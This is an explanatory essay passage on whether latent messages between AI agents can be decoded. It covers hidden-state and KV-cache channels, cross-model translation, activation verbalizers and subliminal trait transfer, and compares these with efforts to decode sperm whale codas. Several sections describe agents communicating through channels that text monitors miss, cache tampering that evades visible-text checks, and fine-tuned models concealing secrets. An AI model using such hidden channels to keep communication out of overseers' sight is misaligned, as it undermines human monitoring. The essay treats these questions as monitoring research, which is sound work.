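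The researchers could have chosen translations by the actions that result, but such translations can leave the listener with false beliefs. In their example, a listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones, and has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". The sender wants to indicate a large hexagon. "Many sides" is true, but it also fits a small shape, so the listener might pull the wrong lever. "Few sides" leads the listener to pull the right lever but believe something false about the shape. Someone monitoring agents would want the true translation, even if it made the agents' task harder.

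The method beat the alternatives tested at translating messages about colors and birds. For colors, a simulated human listener did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with people's own words. In the driving game, which was much harder, the simulated listener had to use a message to guess which of two situations the sender had been in. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages and 77% with messages people had written, compared with 50% by chance.

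To calculate these beliefs, Andreas and colleagues needed the agents' networks, which give the probability of each message in each situation, and records of people playing the same game (nearly 400 games for the driving task). An observer without access to the networks could estimate the same probabilities from a long enough log of messages and the situations in which agents sent them. The method picks each translation from a fixed list of phrases that human players used, so if agents communicate about something no player mentioned, it returns the closest phrase, however poor the match.

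## What can be read from the messages that language-model agents exchange?

Agents in signaling games invent their codes from scratch, so an outsider has little to start from when decoding them. Agents built on language models learn from huge amounts of human text before they exchange any messages, and their latent messages are made from the vectors they learned from that text. If convergence helps decode any machine messages, it should help decode these.

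### Sending hidden states instead of text

Interlat, the system from *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, has a sender that plans and a receiver that acts. The sender writes a plan in tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model produces one at a time. For each token, Interlat saves the last-layer hidden state from which the model chose it, so a plan of 400 tokens gives 400 vectors. An adapter transforms these vectors, which then replace the usual vectors for the plan's words in the receiver's input.

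The receiver has to learn how to use the hidden states in the message. Training rewards it for choosing correct actions, for making different predictions when the message comes from the wrong task, and for making predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. In some training examples, ordinary word vectors replace the start of the message, which makes the hidden states easier to learn. The receiver didn't distinguish right messages from wrong ones for roughly the first 2,000 training steps, then learned to quite suddenly.

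The researchers tested Interlat in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 20 steps to finish a chore. The table shows how often a receiver built on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded.

| What the receiver got | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| the same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| no message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
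| hidden states, randomly rotated | 57.9% | 63.7% |
| hidden states, with no adapter | 4.1% | 4.5% |

The receiver did better with the right message than with a message from another task, so it does use the message's content. But on new tasks the difference was only 3.5 percentage points, and a single agent trained on full written plans did almost as well (64.9%). In the last row, the receiver almost always failed without an adapter, even though it and the sender were versions of the same model. This is because a model's last layer and its input layer use different spaces.

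An eavesdropper who has the sender's weights may not need convergence to read these messages. The model normally passes each last-layer state through one more set of weights to get probabilities for the next token. The eavesdropper could do the same and recover most of the plan word by word, along with the alternatives to which the model gave high probability.

Liu covers 18 works on latent communication up to July 2026 and classifies them by what the sender transmits, which layers of the two models are connected, and how the receiver takes in the message. CIPHER sends an average of the vectors for all possible next words, weighted by probability. Other systems send hidden states, changes in hidden states, or whole key-value caches. Twelve of the 18 works assume that both agents run on the same model, so their messages need no translation. Liu also mentions evidence that checking an agent's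 visible text can miss tampering with the cache sent alongside it.

### Raw states and trained messages

Raw hidden states keep the geometry of the sender's model, but a trained encoder only has to produce vectors that the receiver can use.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* gives a clear example of a trained encoder. Diffusion language models fill in masked text over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. The paper's system keeps both language models frozen and trains an encoder to compress the sender's state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. A second trained module converts these vectors into a form the receiver can use.

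In one test, two agents were each given one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options. The receiving agent answered 72.6% of the questions correctly without messages and 80.8% with them. Its score fell to 46.8% when the researchers substituted messages from a different question, so the messages must carry content specific to the question. A single message sent just before the final decision raised the score to 87.8%, higher than four rounds of exchange did.

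The messages may encode the correct answer's label, because researchers first trained the encoder with a classifier that had to recover that label from the message. This training encourages messages to group by label. Questions about volcanoes and kidneys might produce similar vectors because the answer to both is option C, while two questions about kidneys with different answer labels might produce very different vectors. Even if the geometry of the sender's model matched that of every other model, it would be a poor guide to such a message. With a few labeled examples, though, an outsider could probably train a classifier to read it.

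Trained messages also tend to be task-specific. The researchers found no detectable benefit when they reused a channel on tasks it hadn't been trained for. A decoder fitted to messages from one task might fail on another for the same reason.

Interlat also has a compressed version that falls somewhere in between. A separately trained sender produces as few as eight vectors. Part of its training keeps their average direction close to that of the full message after both pass through the adapter. This preserves a rough summary of the geometry but not the relations among the individual vectors. Using eight vectors cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. Agents still succeeded on 66.4% of familiar tasks, but on new ones they succeeded on 60.5%, slightly worse than with no message at all. So on new tasks, these short messages probably had little useful content for an eavesdropper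 to find.

Researchers have done little to interpret latent messages directly. *HyLaT* (2026), which describes agents that exchange both text and vectors, plotted the vectors and found that they cluster by subject area. Interlat's messages also cluster by task. An eavesdropper would be able to use these clusters to sort messages by topic, but not to work out what any one message means. Success at the task doesn't show what a message means either. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) swapped and removed messages in several systems and found that similar overall gains can have quite different causes, some of which don't depend on the message's specific content.

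### Crossing between model families

If convergence makes agent messages readable, models from one family should be able to use messages from another after a fairly simple translation. The most direct evidence about hidden states comes from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which compared language models that had each learned a single language from unrelated text. The researchers fitted one rotation to align hidden states for parallel sentences. They then took an English model's hidden state for a factual fill-in-the-blank question, rotated it, and inserted it into a German model. The German model usually switched to the English model's answer. Alignment improved with larger models, more training data and more closely related languages.

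This is good evidence for convergence, because a rotation is too constrained to add much content. The method still required paired data, in the form of parallel sentences.

Most systems designed for agents rely on training or on closely related models. *StateBridge* (2026) needs no training but assumes that both agents use the same model. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of different-sized Qwen3 models without an adapter, but only if the caches' dimensions match. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) trains several Gemma-2 models to read and write in a common space, because the caches of separately trained models aren't directly interchangeable. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a mixture of translators, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) writes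 translated vectors into the receiver's cache.

In Interlat, a LLaMA receiver given Qwen's hidden states succeeded on 71.4% of new tasks, about the same as the 70.9% it achieved with hidden states from its own model family. But researchers had trained the receiver on Qwen's hidden states together with the correct actions, so the result shows that LLaMA can learn to use them, not that the two models already represent things alike.

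*Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because both models stay frozen. Its system, HeteroFold, translates key-value caches among Llama, Qwen and Ministral. The researchers run the same texts through both models to get paired vectors, but the models divide text into tokens differently. Qwen treats "unbelievable" as one token, while Ministral splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". HeteroFold pairs tokens by the character position where they end, so Qwen's "unbelievable" goes with Ministral's "able".

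For each layer of the receiver, HeteroFold combines vectors from three sender layers at about the same relative depth. If x is the combined vector, the initial translation is

y = (x − μ₁) Σ₁^(−1/2) R Σ₂^(1/2) + μ₂

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average sender and receiver vectors, and the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how each set of vectors spreads out in each direction. The formula centers the sender's vectors, evens out their spread, applies R (the Procrustes solution for the paired vectors), and then gives the result the receiver's spread and average. A final correction adjusts the map so that the receiver's attention, the process by which it draws on earlier tokens, works as it would if the receiver had processed the text itself.

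The table compares HeteroFold with sending the text and with an older method that fits a linear map by least squares. Scores are out of 100, averaged over all six combinations of sender and receiver.

| Task | Text | HeteroFold | Older map, tokens paired by character | Older map, tokens paired by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, multiple choice | 87.7 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 28.1 |
| Math word problems | 90.2 | 71.4 | 60.4 | 2.3 |
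| Questions that combine several documents | 59.4 | 45.4 | 29.2 | 0.7 |
| Questions about research papers | 44.4 | 30.5 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

Translation has little effect on scores for tasks that involve choosing among a few options, but it lowers scores by between a fifth and a third on the other tasks, which need exact numbers or phrases. This resembles the pattern in similarity scores, where models are more alike in coarse categories than in details. The losses varied a lot, however. On math problems, translation from Ministral to Qwen lowered the score by less than one point, while translation from Qwen to Llama lowered it by about 30.

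The last column shows how much the scores depend on pairing tokens correctly. The older method scored near zero on open-ended tasks when it paired tokens by position, because the two models' tokens soon stopped corresponding. An eavesdropper who misaligned the tokens slightly would have the same problem.

In a few cases, a model did better with another model's translated cache than with the text. Llama answered 90.4% of the science questions correctly using Ministral's translated cache, but 82.8% when it processed the text itself. Ministral is the stronger model at these questions (92.7%), so its cache presumably contains the question and some of the work of answering it. A latent message may therefore reveal conclusions that the sender never wrote down.

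Yun and colleagues also showed that a translated cache can be read by asking the receiver to repeat the original question. They found that the older map put vectors closer to their targets than HeteroFold did but disrupted the receiver's attention more, so someone who judges decoders by the distance between vectors could pick the worse one.

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, in which one model's internal states are fed into the visual input of a model that processes images. The visual input serves as a common entry point, so developers don't have to build a translator for each pair of models. Liu notes that one such system, Vision Wormhole, still needs training, though without labeled data.

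### Latent messages without paired data

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a case of decoding latent agent messages by unpaired translation alone. Methods such as vec2vec work on embeddings of whole texts. The closest evidence about hidden states comes from *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which matched photographs with averaged states from Qwen3-8B. Across pairs of image and text models, the paper's unpaired maps correctly labeled an average of 47% of photographs when there were ten categories. With 100 categories, the right label was among the top five guesses 27% to 30% of the time, depending on the dataset.

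Given HeteroFold's formula, an unpaired version might be possible, because an eavesdropper could estimate the averages and covariances separately for each model, leaving only the rotation R to find. Mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP find such a rotation for text encoders. The eavesdropper's estimates would be off, though, if the agents discussed different topics from those in the comparison texts. HeteroFold's final correction also needs both models to process the same text, so an unpaired version would lose some of HeteroFold's advantage.

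A convincing test would repeat the vec2vec experiment with hidden states from two language models and check whether the translation recovers specific messages. This seems feasible for raw states with existing methods, but there is much less reason to expect it to work on messages from a trained encoder like the one for diffusion models.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

Translating a message from one model's vectors into another's helps people read it only if they can read the second model's vectors. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to describe hidden states in words.

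*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads. Researchers know the text that produced each hidden state, so they can train the oracle on questions with known answers. Training used about a million examples and took 10 hours of graphics-card time for Qwen3-8B. An oracle also works on fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained to read, without further training, but the study didn't test oracles on unrelated models.

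Known answers are also the main way to check whether what an oracle reports is true, but they aren't available for content that no one knows in advance, where an oracle would be most useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of the Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers during most of their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modules together. A verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short English description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector ĥ. The training signal is how close ĥ comes to h, measured as

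fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E averages over many states and h̄ is the average state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well on this measure without being true, or even being in English. Both modules begin as copies of the model under study, and researchers first train them on hidden states paired with summaries of the preceding text. This stage alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and it gives the descriptions their meaning. A further penalty keeps the descriptions from drifting into a private code.

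In one check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to see whether the model's behavior would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description must have captured something the model was using.

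The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims usually fit the text's general subject. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

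Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the hidden state. If a verbalizer always wrote "cello" for states about violins, a reconstructor could learn to reverse the error and lose nothing. The cycle-consistency loss in vec2vec has the same weakness. Some evidence supports this concern. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the states labeled them more accurately than the descriptions did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) responds to the problem by judging each claim in a description separately.

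Still, the descriptions can reveal things that are hard to get from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B inferred facts such as an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than from the essay itself. This held for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Someone monitoring agents would want this kind of information, which a model represents but may not state.

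Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make the output easier to check by first reconstructing the text that produced a hidden state. A separate frozen model then answers questions using only that reconstruction, which a person can inspect. Their approach recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general content than the best competing method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

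Natural language autoencoders transfer to other models only to a limited extent. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, and only the largest model's reconstructions became noticeably worse. By describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and the original's, they recovered the secret word that most of the fine-tuned models had learned to conceal. This would help with agents built on a familiar open model, but not with agents built on an unknown one.

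*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder to describe hidden states from several model families (Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen), with a separate adapter for each model and layer. When a Qwen decoder read Llama's states, its answers scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the correct ones, compared with 0.379 for Llama's own decoder, so changing families lowered the score only slightly. Both scores are modest, and the inputs were no longer than 64 tokens.

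To check whether the fine-tuned decoder was just guessing, the researchers also tested it without any hidden states. It still did fairly well at classification, but much worse at retrieving facts, so a plausible answer about a message's topic or mood is weak evidence that a decoder has read it. Each adapter also needed hundreds of thousands of hidden states paired with their source texts, which an eavesdropper with only the messages wouldn't have.

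### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods are designed to find what a message means, but in subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student, which never saw the instruction, becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

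The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt (the standing instructions) used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The researchers didn't find the effect in Llama 3.1.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher talk more about cats, an effect that would make sense in any model, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of digits. A student with the same weights can best imitate those digits by learning the same shift, so it also learns the preference for cats. When researchers removed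 the shift from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference.

The side effects of a trait differ between models. Blank and colleagues tested whether adding a trait's direction to a model made it better at predicting numbers from a teacher with that trait. It reliably did when the teacher was the same model, but adding OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

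Transfer between different models is possible, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students from two families of small models under many settings. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 6% of runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
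|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is usually far weaker between different models. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of that signal was fairly obvious, since the probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

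A decoder that relies on geometry common to all models would probably miss the trait in the number lists. It would translate their meaning correctly, as lists of numbers, but the trace of the trait lies in how one particular model connects digits with animals. Methods that look for what models share treat such peculiarities as noise. Pooling several models made unpaired translation of images and text more reliable by averaging these peculiarities out.

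Hidden states could be more revealing than text here. The shift behind the trait has a meaning that other models share, so a decoder given the teacher's hidden states might detect the love of cats even while the teacher was writing numbers. The numbers themselves keep only a model-specific trace. In Pythia, much of that trace was how often each number appeared. Otherwise random lists that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers kept 40–92% of the effect. An outsider could notice the unusual frequencies without knowing that they had to do with an animal.

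Someone with a copy of the sender's model could fine-tune it on the suspicious text and see how its preferences change, though the answer might be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colors, using teachers and students built on the same model. Students often also picked up related preferences, such as for other animals in the same group, and a related preference often grew more than the one the teacher had.

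## Are agent codes easier to decode than animal signals?

Morris bases his hope of translating whale speech on the idea that things in the world are related in only one way. He illustrates this with a guessing game from his youth, in which one player thinks of something and the others keep asking which of two things it is closer to. In one round, the answer is closer to Mussolini than to bread, closer to Bill Clinton than to Mussolini, and closer to the computer scientist Grace Hopper than to Clinton. Two guesses later, the players arrive at Claude Shannon. Nobody defines "closer" beforehand, yet most people understand the game on their first try. Morris suggests this is because people's brains have built similar models of the same world.

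He thinks networks do something similar because they have to compress their training data. A network that can't memorize all its data has to combine what different examples have in common, and he argues that there is only one good way to do this for a given architecture and size. This is too strong if taken literally, because two runs of one network can fit the same data with different distances, as runs A and C of the three-word network did. But approximate agreement was enough to translate between English text encoders, so perhaps it would be enough for whales too.

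Morris doesn't spell out the steps. Presumably researchers would train a model on recordings to assign each whale signal a vector, then search for a map from those vectors to the vectors of English sentences. This could work only if whale signals relate to one another roughly as sentences do. A model trained on sound might instead group signals by how they sound, much as a model of spoken English might put "dog" next to "fog". Text models put "dog" near "wolf" because the words occur in similar contexts, and learning this takes a great deal of text.

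### What whale signals are made of

Much of the work on whales comes from Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 2020 that studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. It has more than 50 scientists, according to Infobae's *El mar habla* (2026).

Sperm whales communicate in codas, which are short patterned sequences of clicks. Biologists name codas by their rhythm, so 1+1+3 means two single clicks followed by a group of three, as *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) explains. Maier (2026), in *Listening to the Deep*, counts about 22 types of coda, the two most common of which make up about two-thirds of recordings.

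In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma, Jacob Andreas and colleagues proposed finer units. From nearly 9,000 recordings, they found that codas vary in rhythm, tempo, rubato (slight timing changes that whales use to synchronize with each other) and ornamentation (extra clicks). Infobae reports 156 distinct codas, while *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* reports at least 143 frequent combinations.

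The linguist Gašper Beguš and colleagues then looked at the sound of the clicks themselves. Mother Jones' *A “Humbling” Research Finding* (2026) recounts that they found patterns resembling vowels when they removed the gaps between clicks. In April 2026 they compared how these patterns behave to how vowels behave in Mandarin, Latin and Slovenian.

Some researchers doubt that the vowels are real. One critic told Science News, in *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, that each click consists of several tones in a row, which can create ripples in a recording that were not in the original sound. He also saw no evidence that whales respond to the pattern. Beguš replied that he had always worried about this, and that his team had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment, though that work was still unpublished. He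 also told UC Berkeley writer Spowart that the whales probably control these sounds.

The dispute is only about what the units are. Nobody has established what any coda means, and Beguš's team said so in the April study, according to a Gizmodo article that SoylentNews reposted. Beguš hopes to understand and use about 20 expressions by 2031, including some related to diving and sleep.

CETI's generative model can already produce convincing codas, although no one knows what they mean. Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) built the model, *WhAM*, from a network trained on 797,000 music tracks. This network converts sound into a string of discrete tokens, hides some of them and learns to fill them in. They trained it further on animal sounds and then on 10,160 annotated codas, about six hours of audio. To make a new coda, WhAM hides part of an input sound and fills the gaps in the style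 of a whale.

WhAM converted the sounds of 12 species of marine mammals into synthetic codas. By an automatic measure of acoustic similarity, the results for four of the species were as close to natural codas as one set of natural codas was to another. The same was true of random digital beeps. Five experts could tell synthetic codas from real ones better than chance, but they mistook real codas for synthetic ones 36% of the time. The beeps had no meaning, so a convincing coda is no evidence that WhAM has translated any. Paradise and colleagues stress that WhAM translates only in the acoustic sense.

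The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit, trained another model, NatureLM-audio, first on human speech and music and then on the sounds of many animal species. The project's president, Aza Raskin, says in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Use AI To Decode Animal Communication* that the human audio helps the model understand animals, and that it can name species whose sounds it was not trained on. This suggests that some features of sound carry over from people to animals, but identifying a species does not require knowing what its calls mean.

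### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

In July 2023, the biologist Christian Rutz and other experts argued in *Science* that decoding animal communication was coming within reach (reported in *The code breakers*, 2023). A month later, Yovel and Rechavi (2023) wrote in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* that a successful system would have to use an animal's own signals, do so in several contexts, and get a measurable response like the one the animal would give to another member of its species (reported in The Week's *When and how could humans talk to animals?*).

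One obstacle to decoding animal signals is context. A generative model can make a new signal, but it's very hard to determine when an animal would use it, and people's guesses will always reflect human senses and concerns. Records of behavior partly solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on the timing of whales' clicks, and it could predict both later codas in an exchange and whether the whales would dive. A link between a coda and a dive doesn't depend on a person's idea of what whales care about, though the choice of behaviors to record still does.

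Yovel and Rechavi also argue that researchers must test any AI-generated interpretation with controlled experiments on how the animals respond, because algorithms tend to pick up spurious correlations. People make this mistake too. In *Gašper Beguš on Why Language Doesn’t Make Humans Special*, Mounk mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand people but was reacting to small, unintended movements by its questioners.

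The shuffle test described earlier is a reply to this objection. Paradise and colleagues argue that interacting with animals may be neither necessary nor efficient early in learning to translate, and that avoiding it would be safer, cheaper and ethically simpler. With the test, researchers could reject many bad translators before playing anything to a whale. But a translator that makes a consistent mistake can pass the test, so the last step would probably still require the experiments that Yovel and Rechavi want.

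Their remaining objection is that animals communicate in only a few contexts, such as alarm and courtship. If so, a translator has little structure to work with, and the bounds in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* are encouraging only for complex languages. Whale sounds are complex, but that doesn't answer the objection, because complex signals can have simple meanings. Humpback songs can last half an hour, and the frequencies of their parts follow Zipf's law, a pattern in human languages where the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second most common. Yet biologists think males sing to attract mates. According to Language Log's *Cetacean chatter*, Ellen Garland, who led the study that found this pattern, emphasized that it didn't show combinations of sounds with fixed meanings.

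A small repertoire has an advantage, since observers could learn the meanings of 20 signals one by one by watching what animals do. But that would be ordinary fieldwork, to which unpaired translation and convergence would contribute little.

### Agents and whales, factor by factor

Agents have many advantages as subjects for decoding, most of which don't depend on networks converging. Being able to run or inspect the sender helps people such as its developer, but an eavesdropper may have very little of this access. Convergence helps anyone who has a comparable model of their own.

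| Factor | Agents | Sperm whales | Where the agents' advantage comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | as many messages as the owner generates | 10,160 annotated codas in WhAM's training data | access |
| Known message units | fixed symbols or vectors | still in dispute | access to the message format |
| Overlap with human topics | large for language-model agents | some, such as food and danger | human training data, which also promotes convergence |
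| Sender's internal states | the owner can record them | tags record sound and movement from outside | access |
| Replay and intervention | exact, and easy to repeat | playback at sea | access |
| Creating paired data | feed in known inputs | observe the context of each coda | access |
| Stability of the code | may change when agents retrain | whole clans share dialects | whales have the advantage |

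Six hours of codas is very little data. Because two of the 22 types are so common, a coda's type can carry at most about 3 bits of information. The types of all 10,160 codas would then carry at most about 31,000 bits, equal to about 20,000 letters of English (at roughly 1.5 bits per letter), or a short story. Using the finer units raises this limit to 7.2 bits per coda if whales used all 143 combinations equally often, and the whole collection would then match just under 50,000 letters. Outsiders may have less data, since Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, got 1,952 codas from the 63 public recordings they analyzed.

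By comparison, Levy and colleagues had their agents' messages about some 118,000 photographs and could have generated more by showing the agents more pictures. They had this advantage because they had access to the agents. Someone who intercepts one short exchange has less data than CETI does. Convergence could partly make up for this shortage by narrowing the choice of maps, but even mini-vec2vec used tens of thousands of vectors.

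**Known message units.** An agent's message usually arrives as symbols from a fixed alphabet or as vectors of a fixed length, so a decoder doesn't have to work out whether the silence between two symbols matters. By contrast, researchers had studied sperm whale codas for decades before anyone proposed that they contain vowels. This advantage comes from the digital format, so an eavesdropper who knows the format has it too. But the advantage is limited because the symbols may not be the units of meaning. In one of the codes described earlier, the effect of a single bit depended on the bits around it.

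Convergence probably matters most when agents communicate about the same topics as humans. Agents built on language models have learned from human text and mostly do work that people give them, so their hidden states for a plan or a question resemble those of models we can already read. The shared topics would help even without convergence, because a decoder could guess what the agents are likely to be discussing. Agents that have only played a signaling game may lack this background, and their symbols might mean "brighter than the other picture". Whales share some concerns with people, but they perceive much of their world through echolocation, for which English has few words.

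A developer can record every hidden state behind an agent's message and use the decoding tools described in the previous section. CETI records whales with underwater microphones and body tags, neither of which measures brain activity. Convergence helps here only when the sender is an unfamiliar model and someone wants to reuse decoding tools built for another one.

**Replay and intervention.** *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) measured how much choosing what the sender reacts to helps with decoding. The title refers to a story, probably untrue, that Captain Cook's expedition asked for an animal's name and wrote down the answer without knowing what question the other person thought he was answering. A learner who has seen kangaroos only on grass can't tell whether a word means "kangaroo" or "grass", and more scenes of kangaroos on grass won't help.

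The researchers invented the vocabularies, so they knew every correct meaning, and used language models as the speakers. In 50 randomly generated worlds, they eliminated every wrong match by choosing scenes on which the remaining guesses disagreed. Another round recovered more of the untranslated words without adding any errors. Without the chosen scenes, that round recovered little and could add a false translation.

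This takes only a new input and another run with an agent, but with whales it requires playing a convincing coda to the right animal at the right moment. Sperm whales dive for up to 50 minutes and surface for about 10, and WhAM's codas may not yet be good enough for playback. The method doesn't need the learner and the speaker to represent the world alike, so agents have an advantage here only because researchers can access them more easily.

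A developer can create paired data by showing an agent thousands of labeled pictures and recording its messages. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) uses such data to build a dictionary that matches each invented word with a human concept. The method needs a complete set of correct labels drawn from a limited list of concepts. The paper also found that neither of the two types of agent code it tested combined words as systematically as a natural language does, so even with paired data, the dictionary may not be tidy.

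Language Hat's *whales and other aliens* quotes the journalist Ross Andersen, who writes that translation models need some existing samples to start and that CETI hopes to piece together the first whale samples itself. Each sample takes time at sea, and an observer may not notice what prompted the coda.

### Does convergence reach animals?

Whale brains would have to represent the world somewhat as neural networks do for convergence to help decode whale signals. The nearest evidence comes from people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared networks with human brain activity. All of them used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, while volunteers read passages, listened to stories such as *The Little Prince*, or viewed pictures and films.

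Of the 25 studies, 22 used the same basic method. Researchers give a person and a network the same material, then fit a linear map that predicts the person's brain responses from the network's hidden states. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is called the brain score.

In one of the studies, brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size. In another, training models to follow instructions raised alignment by an average of 6%, although a third study found no significant benefit after controlling for size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the platonic representation hypothesis.

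That seems too generous. Lin and colleagues, whose study the review includes, compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same width and design. Controlling for width shrank the benefit of size and sometimes reversed it. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a linear map more numbers to work with, much as width inflates CKA. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were nearly as close to the brain as models trained on billions, and that getting better at predicting text brought them no closer. If brains and networks were both approaching one model of reality, we would expect the extra training to help.

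A high brain score is also weak evidence that a decoder would work. Fitting the linear map requires paired data. Because the map can stretch a space, a high score doesn't mean that the brain and the network place the same things close together. A few of the studies compared distances directly. The unpaired alignment of brain scans described earlier is better evidence, but it matched people with other people rather than with networks.

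The evidence covers human brains, often while people process human language, which sperm whales can't do. Whales and people are both mammals that need to recognize food, danger and their young, which might give their brains some common structure. It is unknown how much of that structure remains given their different senses, or whether networks trained on human data share it.

Even if whale brains and neural networks represented the world in the same way, that wouldn't make whale signals readable. English, Spanish and Japanese speakers have much the same brains and see the same animals, but their words for a dog are "dog", "perro" and "inu", and the sounds don't reveal that these words mean the same thing. Unpaired translation between human languages relies on how people use words across very large collections of text, and nobody has a comparable record of how whales use codas.

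The experiments with artificial agents raise the same doubt. Agents with identical vision developed codes that only weakly resembled their visual representations, even though they were communicating about what they saw. Whales might not be doing even that. Codas carry information about identity, and a whale could represent squid, sharks and calves as we do while using codas mainly to show which clan it belongs to. There would then be no correspondence between codas and English sentences to find, however similar the brains were.

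### When animals are the easier case

A signal that a whole population shares and uses in front of observers can be easier to decode than a private code. Beguš gives the example of monkeys that use different alarm calls for danger from above and danger on the ground. A biologist who repeatedly sees an eagle after one call and a leopard after another is collecting paired data without access to the monkeys' brains. Such calls are often innate. Beguš says a vervet monkey raised among another species would still make its own species' calls, so a dictionary compiled from one troop should remain useful for other troops and later generations.

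Sperm whale codas are less uniform. Whales live in stable groups that belong to larger clans, each with its own dialect, and biologists believe the whales learn these dialects from one another. *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* (2023) distinguishes a whale's repertoire (which codas it makes) from its style (the finer timing within them). A dictionary for one clan might therefore fail for another. Still, many whales share a clan's dialect, and researchers can add new recordings to old ones. WhAM's training data, for example, goes back two decades.

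An agent code may work only for one pair of agents from one training run. In the cross-play experiment with the drone and the ground vehicle, the agents did worse with messages from another run than with no messages, and relabeling the symbols recovered little of the loss. If the developers retrain the agents, a decoder may have to start again. In these experiments, convergence didn't make the codes from separate runs alike, although it was supposed to prevent this problem by making the runs alike.

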